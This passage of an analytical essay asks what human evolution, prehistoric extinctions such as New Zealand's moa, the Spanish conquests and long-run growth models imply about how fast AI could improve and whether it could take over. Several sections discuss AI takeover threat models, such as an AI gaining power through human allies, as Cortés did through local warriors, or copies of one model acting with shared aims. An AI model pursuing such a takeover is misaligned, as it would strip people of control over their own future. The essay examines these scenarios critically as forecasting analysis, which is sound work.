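
Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes the cultural explanation more precise in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden surge in ability.) Nearly all of what an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. Its young inherit only its genes, which selection has altered only slightly. In humans, culture also passes on part of what each generation learns.

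Pope estimates how much faster culture can change than genes by assuming that a brain makes two small adjustments a second. Over a 20-year generation, that is about 1.2 billion adjustments, while natural selection takes a single step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture would change more than 100,000 times as fast as genes. So brains could have improved gradually and still led to a sudden acceleration in progress once people could pass on enough of what they learned.

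In Pope's view, AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and starting again with one small change to the design. They usually train the next model from scratch, but with much more computing power. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest. Recovering all of that effort would add 11%, far less than a factor of 100,000.

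These figures are guesses, and an adjustment in a brain is not really comparable to a step of natural selection. But even if Pope is wrong by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be over a hundred times as fast. A better objection is that after training, a model may do millions of tasks for its users but keeps nothing from those tasks unless its developers train it further on the records. A good way to retain and pool that experience would be a smaller version of the human step.

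Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible by other routes. AIs might do so much of the research on AI that each advance speeds up the next, or they might gather new data on whatever they needed to learn. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human case, since neither would suddenly release a form of learning many thousands of times faster than anything before it. He thinks forecasters should study those mechanisms directly, without drawing on human evolution.

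### Steps that happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding objects to the idea that AI will be to us what we are to chimpanzees. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, acquired symbolic language, which let them describe the world in general terms, and technology that each generation could improve. A species can make the leap from no physics to some physics only once, because any later physics only improves on what it already has. Vinding therefore thinks future machines will not be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. We already have some idea of the physical limits on any computer and of how rivals compete for resources.

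Vinding also thinks the range of human ability is wide. Computers could beat a novice at chess in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. The highest human rating ever is 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. A beginner rated 300 is therefore more than three times as far from the best human rating as that rating is from perfect play. Vinding concedes that chess is a narrow test. Chess also limits how good a player can be, while engineering and persuasion have no obvious limit of that kind.

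He is probably right that the first invention of language can't be repeated, but other abilities could also appear for the first time. People have never been able to copy a trained mind or edit the design of their own brains, and software might do both. AI Impacts, which also treats a rise from nothing as a special case, gives a reason not to expect too much from such abilities. An important new ability would show up in broader measures, such as how well people can turn resources into profit, and those rarely jump suddenly when a new technology appears.

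### Where the gap before farming comes in

Vinding also points out that these leaps came long after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, through cultural changes among people who presumably had much the same mental potential as we do. Here the gap before farming counts against the simple form of the argument for fast takeoff, because it suggests that the change in the brain was not enough by itself. The brain change may still have been the harder part, since the ice-age climate also held people back.

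Yudkowsky replies that 10,000 years, or even several hundred thousand, is an instant in evolutionary time. Alexander illustrates this by matching the history of animal intelligence, which he starts 500 million years ago, to the history of AI, which he starts in 1955. On that scale, the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees split correspond to about one year of AI research. He calls the comparison forced, and it is, but extending it to 2026 shows what must be true for Yudkowsky's reply to hold.

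| Event | Years ago | Equivalent in AI's history |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lineages separate | 7 million | about a year |
| Oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils | 300,000 | 16 days |
| Basic modern abilities probably in place | 100,000 | 5 days |
| First signs of domestication | 12,000 | 15 hours |

On this scale, the whole gap before farming takes about two weeks, and a forecaster could fairly call both the new brain and its effects sudden. But the conversion speeds everything up about seven million times. That might be reasonable for the search for better designs, since developers can try a new one in months or less, while evolution needed thousands of years. It makes no sense for the changes that followed. People in the Near East took 4,000 years to go from foraging to farming villages, which the conversion would shrink to five hours, too short for any crop to ripen.

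The time evolution took to get from apes to humans may help us estimate how soon a much better AI could follow a mediocre one, but not how long that AI would then need to change the world, because evolution did not set the pace of what people did with their brains.

The comparison with living apes also leaves out the species between them and us. *Homo erectus* spread over most of the Old World and probably had some language, but it never became dominant as we have. Yudkowsky regards it as a slightly worse human that had nothing like our effect. Christiano's side can at least cite it as evidence that intermediate minds existed. Such minds look rarer than they were because all the species that had them died out.

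### The search for a simple core

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, revived the argument for a jump in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. He points to the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a largely uniform learning system repeated some 100 million times. The instructions for building it fit into a rather small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

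He does not expect large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to reach that kind of ability, however large they become. He expects a new approach to get there with far less, and guesses that one consumer graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI. He also guesses that getting from a first impressive result to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. The forecast *AI 2027* put the same step at millions of person-years.

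Christiano usually answers that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare, but gives examples of simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians might also have missed an elegant proof of the Riemann hypothesis all this time, even though proving it would bring them fame and a million dollars.

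The cortex shows that a learning system of modest size can do what people do, but not that it can do so quickly or alone. The cortical design that Byrnes admires stayed the same while humans took a hundred thousand years or more, and billions of lives, to get from stone tools to rockets. An AI could skip much of that by reading, but its power would then depend on the human record as well as on its learning core, as the cultural hypothesis implies.

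### What AI's progress can settle so far

By October 2026, AI had been improving steeply for several years. Progress had been fairly steady on broad measures, such as combined test scores or the length of the tasks that systems can complete. On single tests it had sometimes been much more abrupt, with the best score rising from almost zero to nearly full marks within months.

The same steady improvement can look gradual on one measure and sudden on another. Suppose a task has ten steps and an AI must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 60% of the time, it completes the task less than 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. An AI can therefore start succeeding at a task suddenly without any sudden change in the system, and smooth progress in an underlying skill may still have abrupt effects on the world.

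AI systems that still fail at things people find easy already do a good deal of paid work, especially in programming. People do the parts the systems can't, as Ngo expected. This favours Christiano on one point, because AI below the human level would be nearly useless if it were like a chimpanzee, and the first valuable system would then come as a shock.

There is also some evidence about self-improvement. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but thought the interval might be a month, or an hour. AI companies have now used their own systems to help write their code for well over a year, and this has not led to uncontrolled, accelerating improvement. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that writing code under human direction is not yet the kind of self-improvement he meant.

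Steady progress does not rule out a threshold further on, since someone watching only a reactor's output would get little warning before it went critical. Steady progress is even weaker evidence about Byrnes's forecast, which concerns a method that nobody has yet found. He would expect language models to improve smoothly whether or not he is right about the core.

Christiano proposed testing whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he expects that it will. A four-year doubling would take growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate, and it hasn't happened. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near normal until an AI takes over, partly because regulation slows the use of anything less powerful. Ordinary growth before either happens is therefore compatible with both views.

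## How humans came to dominate other species and each other

Economic output changed little before farming, but hunter-gatherers spread over most of the world's land, changed which plants grew there and probably helped kill off many of the largest animals. Some of these changes took tens of thousands of years, and others took only a century or two.

### New continents, fire and the Neanderthals

People reached Australia at least 50,000 years ago, and perhaps 65,000 if the dates from one disputed site are right. They had to cross open water tens of kilometres wide, even with the low seas of the ice age. They were in the Americas by about 15,000 years ago, and footprints in New Mexico suggest 21,000 or more. By roughly 13,000 years ago they were hunting near the southern tip of South America.

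Foragers also burned vegetation, to drive game or to encourage fresh growth. Charcoal in the sediments of Lake Malawi, in south-eastern Africa, increases from about 85,000 years ago. The forest there had recovered before when the climate grew wetter, but this time it did not. People are the most likely cause, but charcoal doesn't show who or what started a fire. The early Australian record is hard to interpret for the same reason, though Aboriginal people were certainly managing large areas with fire when Europeans arrived.

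Neanderthals had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years when modern humans began to settle there around 47,000 years ago. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, so the two shared the continent for some 7,000 years, though probably for less time in any one region. People with ancestors from outside Africa owe roughly 1% to 2% of their DNA to Neanderthals, mostly from interbreeding between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. Neanderthals were few, so they may have disappeared partly because modern humans absorbed some of them.

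Modern humans would have needed only a slight advantage to replace the Neanderthals over a period that long. If they began as 1% of the people in a region and their numbers grew by 0.18% a year relative to the Neanderthals', or just under 5% a generation, they would make up 99% after about 5,000 years. Warmer clothes or wider contacts between groups could have given them that advantage, so the Neanderthals' disappearance is weak evidence that modern humans were much cleverer.

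Modern humans did not always win, either. They lived in the Levant about 120,000 to 90,000 years ago, but the remains from some later sites there are Neanderthal. If modern humans had an advantage in intelligence then, it was not enough to keep them in the region.

### The large animals

Around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, according to *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018). Ritchie (2021) counts more than 178 large mammal species lost. Losses varied greatly between continents. The table gives widely used but rough figures for genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals.

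| Region | Modern humans present from | When most of the losses came | Share of large genera lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | at least 50,000 years ago | by about 40,000 years ago | nearly 90% |
| South America | about 15,000 years ago | about 13,000 to 11,000 years ago | about 80% |
| North America | at least 15,000 years ago | about 13,000 to 11,500 years ago | about 70% |
| Europe and northern Asia | about 50,000 years ago | in stages, from 50,000 to 4,000 years ago | about 35% |
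| Africa | their first appearance | scattered over a long period | about 20% |

Losses were heaviest where the animals had never met humans of any kind and lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. This pattern is much of the evidence that hunting caused the losses. It also suggests that prey have time to adapt when hunters' skills improve slowly.

Climate change is a serious rival explanation for the extinctions in North America and northern Eurasia. The ice sheets were melting, the Younger Dryas brought back severe cold for a time, and the dry grassland that fed the mammoths gave way to forest and wet tundra. People had also lived in North America for at least 2,000 years before most of the animals disappeared. Archaeologists have found good evidence of human kills for only a few of the species lost there, chiefly mammoths and mastodons, and they have found hardly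 any kill sites in Australia.

But earlier ice ages had also ended without losses on this scale. Some animals also survived for thousands of years longer on islands that people had not reached. Mammoths lasted until about 4,000 years ago on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, and ground sloths in the Caribbean outlived their mainland relatives by several thousand years. *Scientists' warning*, a review of threats to island wildlife, calls the evidence that people caused extinctions overwhelming for Madagascar and the Pacific islands, but says that researchers still dispute the human role in the Caribbean and the Mediterranean.

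Recent global comparisons mostly find that the spread of people predicts the losses better than changes in climate do, though some studies of North America still attribute them mainly to climate. The two causes could easily have worked together, since a herd that has lost most of its pasture can't replace many animals killed by hunters. People were probably the decisive cause in most places, with climate adding to the losses in the north.

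The losses were also large by weight. Our World in Data estimates that the combined mass of wild land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago to about 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago, a loss of a quarter by about the time farming began. Even if climate caused half of that loss, people who produced almost nothing by modern standards had a large effect on other species.

### New Zealand, the fast case

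The evidence from New Zealand is much clearer, because people arrived recently and the dates are reliable. The islands had no land mammals except bats. Their largest animals were moa, several species of flightless birds that ranged from under 50 kilograms to over 200.

Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa* describes work by Richard Holdaway and colleagues, who estimated from the genes of living Māori that about 400 Polynesians founded the settlement in the early fourteenth century. They then simulated how the population could have grown from 400 to the roughly 100,000 people who lived there when Europeans arrived in the mid-eighteenth century. The simulation put the population at about 1,500 at the height of moa hunting, roughly one person for every 100 square kilometres, and at fewer than 2,000 by 1400. The moa were extinct within 120 years.

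Another team, led by George Perry, estimated that moa survived somewhat longer. It selected the most reliable of 653 radiocarbon dates on moa remains, and dated the arrival of people from rat droppings and rat-gnawed seeds, because the rats came in the settlers' canoes. Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction of New Zealand's moa* (2014) reports that the last birds most likely died between 1440 and 1445, less than 200 years after people came. Large and small moa disappeared at about the same time, though a few birds survived in remote mountains for the final 50 years before extinction.

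Sources disagree mostly about when people arrived in New Zealand. *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* gives a date of about 1280. *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand's Moa* (Archaeology, 2014) says hunting on the South Island began after a volcanic eruption in about 1314 and the birds were gone by about 1425. In *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* (2024), Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues simulated the settlement tens of thousands of times and kept the runs that best matched the dated sites and the later population. The best runs began with about 500 people arriving between 1233 and 1257. Across the extremes of these estimates, the moa lasted between 110 and 210 years after people arrived.

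Such a small population could wipe out the moa because the birds bred slowly. Perry's team assumed 58,000 birds and 100 settlers whose numbers grew by 1% a year, and found that a catch of about five birds per person per year would wipe out the moa within 200 years. The settlers would catch 500 birds in the first year, less than 1% of the total. By the end, about 730 people would want some 3,700 birds a year, over 6% of the original number. With 500 settlers instead of 100, one bird per person per year would give the same catch. The settlers need not have hunted intensively or meant to wipe out the moa.

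Besides hunting, the settlers contributed to the extinctions by burning forest and bringing rats and dogs. Extinctions also followed people's first arrival elsewhere. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* finds that bird extinctions peaked about 840 BCE, as people reached islands in the western Pacific and the Canaries, and again about 1300 CE, when they had reached Hawaii, the Marquesas and New Zealand. At the second peak, bird species were dying out at about 80 times the normal rate. Because the peaks coincide with settlement rather than with any one change in climate, they also strengthen the case that people caused extinctions on the continents.

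Some people doubt that a few hunters could have wiped out the mammoths. Holdaway's team thinks the extinction of New Zealand's moa answers that doubt, and it does show that a small number of people can wipe out large animals. But moa had never faced any predator on the ground, whereas mammoths had lived with wolves and lions, so extinctions on the continents could well have been slower.

### Arriving with the knowledge already made

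The settlers brought ocean-going canoes, stone tools, crops and skill in using fire to New Zealand. People elsewhere had taken many thousands of years to develop these, so the settlers did not have to invent anything before they changed the country. The 90,000 years before farming include the time people needed to build up such knowledge, while New Zealand shows how quickly they could use it in a new place.

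In this respect AI looks more like the Polynesian settlers than like the first *Homo sapiens*, because a model trained on human writing also starts with knowledge that others worked out. The same happened again when Europeans brought new foods to New Zealand. Māori quickly took up potatoes, turnips, cabbages and chickens in the late eighteenth century, according to *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens*. They had gone without these foods for centuries because nobody had brought any, not because raising them was hard to learn.

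The settlers destroyed the moa much faster than they populated the country. At the growth rate Tomlinson and colleagues infer, a little over 1% a year, the population doubled about every 67 years and took some five centuries to pass 100,000. The extinctions also harmed the settlers. Once the easy prey had gone, warfare increased and people built fortified villages, and food seems to have stayed scarce until European contact. A forecaster who cites New Zealand as evidence for a fast transformation by AI should therefore say whether they mean a rise in production or irreversible damage, because the case supports only the second.

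The comparison also fails because people are in a different position from the moa. The moa had about five generations to become wary of people, which was too few. They could not warn each other of danger on the next island, organize a response or stop the canoes from landing. People build AI systems, can study them before running them and choose which ones to run. The settlers could also live off the land from the day they arrived, while an AI needs electricity and computer chips, which for now depend on human workers.

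Institutions protect people, but they can also be used against them. People have bargained with other groups, taken their leaders hostage and recruited them against their neighbours, none of which anyone could have done with a moa. This is why some forecasters look to conquest for a closer precedent.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, used three early sixteenth-century conquests to dispute the common assumption that an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined.

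Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He took the emperor hostage, had to fight his way out of the capital in 1520 and began the final assault on it in May 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire, which was even larger, with 168 soldiers in 1532. He captured its ruler, Atahualpa, in an ambush while an Inca army of about 40,000 waited nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, set out to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. He took Goa and Malacca from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did. But his attack on Aden failed in 1513 and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in saying he had completed the plan by 1513.

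Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain the Europeans' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He guesses that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, from long practice at this kind of expedition. He concludes that an AI might need only a modest advantage in technology and cunning to take power, and might do it through human allies who followed its advice, without an army of robots.

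Critics answered that disease was the main reason the invaders won. Smallpox had probably reached the Incas before Pizarro did, and a succession war broke out after an epidemic killed their ruler and his heir. In Mexico, smallpox weakened the capital before the city fell. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had seized the emperor, that it also struck Cortés's local allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. He argued that even if smallpox had removed 90% of the defenders' strength, the invaders would still have beaten a force a thousand times their size, rather than ten thousand times.

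That arithmetic assumes that a state that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps a tenth of its power. One critic thought it would keep far less, because nobody would know whose orders to follow. Kokotajlo suggested a comparison with the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europeans, but small bands of outsiders did not take over their kingdoms. This is a fair but imperfect test of whether an epidemic alone is enough to make such conquests possible, because Europe's neighbours were dying of the same plague, whereas the Spaniards in Mexico mostly had some immunity to smallpox.

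Local allies matter at least as much. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors attacked the Aztec capital, so the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. One could equally describe the war as a revolt by the Aztecs' neighbours, chiefly the Tlaxcalans, in which a small foreign force decided the outcome and later broke its promises. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* likewise gives several causes, including the invaders' daring, their horses and guns, and divisions within both empires. Kokotajlo came to accept that the conquests required some disorder of this kind, but he pointed out that civil wars and resentful subjects are common.

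The advantage in weapons may also have been larger than he allows. A military historian quoted in the discussion put indigenous American armies thousands of years behind those of Eurasia. The decisive differences were horses, iron weapons and disciplined formations, so even a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages. In the Indian Ocean, local fleets could do almost nothing against Portuguese warships. If the advantage was that large, these cases show how much a small force can achieve when it is far ahead in the one thing that decides battles.

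Kokotajlo argues that luck can't explain three such conquerors coming from one corner of Europe in one generation, and that few similar attempts failed. One that did was led by Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520. He took several hundred men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them got back to Spanish territory. The last independent Maya kingdom also held out until 1697. There were still too many successes to put down to chance, but they came where the conquerors could seize an empire's single capital and recruit its enemies.

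The conquests show that one side can take control in a few years even when the other has nearly all the people and wealth. They are much weaker evidence that a slight advantage is enough to do this.

### Three things that "taking over" can mean

When people say that humans took over the world, they may mean that humans greatly affected it, that they control what happens to others, or that they acted with one purpose. The cases in this section fit these claims to very different degrees.

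| Case | Great effect | Control over others | Unity of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moa hunters in New Zealand | Every species of moa extinct | Could kill the birds, but had no means of managing their numbers | None needed |
| Smallpox in the Americas | Killed a large share of the people | None | None |
| Spaniards in Mexico and Peru | Ended two empires | Yes, through local allies and puppet rulers | Little, since they also fought each other |
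| Humanity today | On almost every habitat | Over most large animals, but not over microbes | Little |

Biomass, the total weight of living things, measures only one kind of dominance. Bar-On and colleagues estimated it for every major group of organisms, counting only the carbon they contain. People account for about 0.06 billion tonnes out of 550 billion, or 0.01%. Bacteria weigh over a thousand times more than people, and termites weigh about the same as people. But among mammals, livestock make up about 60% of the total, people 36% and wild mammals 4%.

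People and their domestic mammals now far outweigh wild mammals, and much of that imbalance developed in less than two centuries. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals, on land and at sea, weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, while people and domestic mammals weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, or about 18 times as much.

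Comparisons with the time before humans are much less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for quoting the early figures without the uncertainty that Bar-On and colleagues had pointed out. Weight is also a bad measure of control. Cattle and pigs outweigh humanity, but humans decide where they live and when they die. Other measures of effect, such as movement, have the same defect. People and their vehicles move more mass than all land animals do (*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*), but commuters don't gain control over anything by riding a train to work.

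### The second species argument

People who fear losing control to AI are mostly talking about the second meaning. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk, presents the argument that advanced AIs would be like another advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is frightening. He calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" and values it mainly as an aid to intuition.

Richard Ngo spelled out the steps in *AGI safety from first principles*:

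1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.
2. Those AIs will act on their own in pursuit of large, long-term goals.
3. By default, their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Such AIs would therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Human history bears mainly on the last step of Ngo's argument. He starts from the claim that people control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs became better at both, people might end up in something like the position of gorillas, whose survival depends on what humans decide. Ngo doesn't treat this as certain even if the first three steps hold, because the outcome would also depend on how fast AI improved, how well people understood it, how tightly they restricted its use and how well they worked together.

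One reply is that humans rose as thousands of groups that competed, traded and fought, not as a single agent, so AIs might be just as divided, and people could play one against another. How much this helps depends on what the weaker side has to offer. Divisions among humans did not help the moa, and may have hurt them, because another band could eat the birds that one band spared. The Tlaxcalans had warriors and food that the Spaniards badly needed, and they won real privileges under Spanish rule, though not the independence they had fought for. People would start with control of much that AIs need, including electricity, hardware and legal permission to act, but they would lose some bargaining power if AIs learned to supply these themselves.

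Conquerors can also keep power while fighting each other. Pizarro's fellow conquerors fought a civil war in Peru and murdered him in 1541, yet the Spaniards kept the country. Kokotajlo expects that AIs could likewise take over while competing fiercely with each other. That is possible, but the Spaniards shared a language, a religion and a king, and nobody knows whether separately built AIs would share anything comparable.

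The reply is a stronger objection to the takeover reading, in which the rise of the first intelligent species shows what the first advanced AI could do. Humans became dominant as a species, but no single band, tribe or nation has ever controlled the whole world. Human history therefore gives some support to the idea that AIs in general could come to dominate people, but very little to the idea that the first advanced AI would. The main reason to expect that it would is that copies of one model could be far more alike in their aims than any group of people has been, and human history contains no example of that.

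## Growth models that cover all of human history

Some economists fit an equation to the size of the human economy over thousands or even millions of years, then run it forward to estimate how soon growth might speed up again. Because they use the whole record, they avoid arguments about whether a particular conquest or extinction is a fair example.

These models usually use world output as their measure of size. Nobody recorded world output until recently, so researchers estimate it for earlier times from population. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so output was roughly the number of people multiplied by the cost of keeping one person alive. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, published an analysis that starts with world output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people at $400 each in 1990 prices.

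### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided history into growth modes, long periods in which world output doubles at a steady rate. He took a series by the economist Brad De Long and replaced its oldest figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The resulting series had 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BCE. He then looked for the combination of exponential curves that best fit the data.

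| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million years ago | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The first speed-up is relative to the growth of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming it would speed up growth by a factor similar to the past ones. Dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years by about 150 gives roughly 15 days, and using each of the three past factors separately gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every 15 days would be some 20 million times larger after a year, if nothing stopped it. Hanson called such suggestions fantastic.

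The change from one mode to the next should also be quick. Suppose farming starts as 1% of the economy and doubles every 909 years while hunting hardly grows. Farming needs about 13 doublings to reach 99%, or some 12,000 years, which is a twentieth of the time hunting took to double once. So when a new mode grows more than a hundred times as fast as the old one, the transition will usually take less than one doubling time of the old economy. Quick transitions follow from the size of the speed-up, so they aren't a second regularity in the data.

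Industry has taken over more gradually, because it made farming more productive instead of just displacing it. In Hanson's fitted model, industry's weight in overall growth rises from 10% to 90% over about 430 years, nearly half the time the economy took to double under farming. He illustrated an equally gradual change to a growth mode in which the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks. If that change first became noticeable in 2041, then by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

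In this model, the long gap before farming reflects a very slow growth mode. The 290,000 years between the Jebel Irhoud fossils and the first farms amount to about 1.3 doublings, and the 90,000 years of the delay reading amount to 0.4. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, and at that pace 1.3 doublings take about 25 years. A forecaster who counts in doublings therefore has no reason to expect a delay of tens of thousands of years, or even a century, before AI transforms the world.

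The two-week forecast is much less secure than it looks. Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves together, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for the three-mode version. The four-curve version puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. Hanson preferred the three-mode version, but it did worse when he fitted both to data up to 1900 and compared their predictions for the twentieth century. The three-mode version predicted that output would grow 22-fold and the four-curve version predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

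Three speed-ups are also a very small sample. Even if they and the next one come from the same distribution, there is a 50% chance that the size of the next will fall outside the range of the first three. The timing is even less certain. The new mode was due in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on what Hanson assumed would stay constant between modes.

The model implied that industry and the older economy would be equally important in 2020, and that output would by then be growing at about 5.5% a year, on the way to 11% or more. From 2000 to 2019 it grew at about 3.7% a year. Hanson has become more cautious about some of this. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he describes the data on foragers and early farmers as "pretty poor". But he still expects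 a change that, within five years of starting, would have the economy doubling every month or faster.

### More people, more ideas

To explain why growth sped up, Hanson suggested that a new mode might become possible only once the economy had reached a certain size. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, had already proposed a more definite cause. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Better technology then feeds more people, who invent more.

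In the simplest version of Kremer's model, the amount of land is fixed and output is

*Y* = *Ap*^α

Here *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer makes two further assumptions. Technology grows at the rate *gp*, where *g* is the inventiveness of one person. And population rises until income per person, *Y*/*p*, is back at subsistence. The second assumption keeps *Ap*^(α−1) constant, so a 1% rise in population requires a rise of (1 − α)% in technology. Putting the two together gives

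growth rate of population = *gp*/(1 − α)

Kremer tested the prediction that population growth rates rise in proportion to the number of people, using population estimates going back a million years. They show about 170 million people at the start of the first century, growing at 0.06% a year, and about 3 billion in 1960, growing at 2%. Population size also predicted the growth rate in three other sets of estimates.

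He also found something like a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut several groups of people off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
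| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | less than 0.01 | none left |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars but lagged behind the Old World, mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians had the small toolkit that Henrich tried to explain. The people of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that the four inhabited regions had a one in 24 chance of falling in this order at random, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

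That calculation treats every order as equally likely if population has no effect on invention. But large regions have other advantages. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate, which might be enough to explain why Australia fell behind. Tasmania may also have been more densely populated than Australia, which would not fit the ranking. Kremer reasonably attributes this to Australia's deserts. His comparison still supports the idea that isolation and small populations slow invention, though five regions are too few to show that the effect is proportional.

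### An equation that reaches infinity

Growth that speeds up with size is called hyperbolic, and the usual equation for it is

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*B*)

The growth rate is then *aY*^*B*. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Kremer's simplest model, with population in place of output, has *B* equal to 1. The solution is

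*Y* = [*aB*(*T* − *t*)]^(−1/*B*)

which becomes infinite when the time *t* reaches the date *T*.

Each doubling of output takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the last, or 68% as long when *B* is 0.55. If the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, the next would take 13, then 9, then 6. Infinitely many such doublings would take about 41 years in total, so output would be infinite by around 2060.

No real quantity can become infinite, and the most famous forecast that one would has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and announced, apparently tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

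Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, hoped that allowing for chance would remove the infinity. Wars, plagues and lucky inventions push an economy off any smooth curve, and the effects last because a setback also slows later growth. He added random shocks to the model at every moment, using mathematics that economists had developed for share prices. When he fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BCE, he estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

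Chance greatly affected the timing but not the outcome. When Roodman ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE, one simulated history reached infinity before 3000 BCE, while others had not by 5000 CE. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date was 2047, give or take 16 years. That is earlier than the date from simple doublings, partly because growth in recent decades has been slower than the long-run pattern. The chance of never reaching infinity was about one in 10^69, but that figure assumes the equation is correct.

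Roodman tested his model by fitting it, for each date, only to earlier data and checking where actual output fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at about the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1990 output has been lower than the model predicted. The three high results in a row suggest that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier trend in a way the model can't fully reproduce.

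The predicted date of infinite output also depends heavily on which centuries one uses. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth between about 1 and 500 CE points to a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 points to about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 points to the late twentieth century.

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century or two of steady growth suggests, not as a literal forecast. People cite the model as support for very fast growth, but when he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

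### How much the early figures can bear

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the sources of the early population data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth had sped up steadily since the first farms. A single rise in the growth rate in the centuries around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

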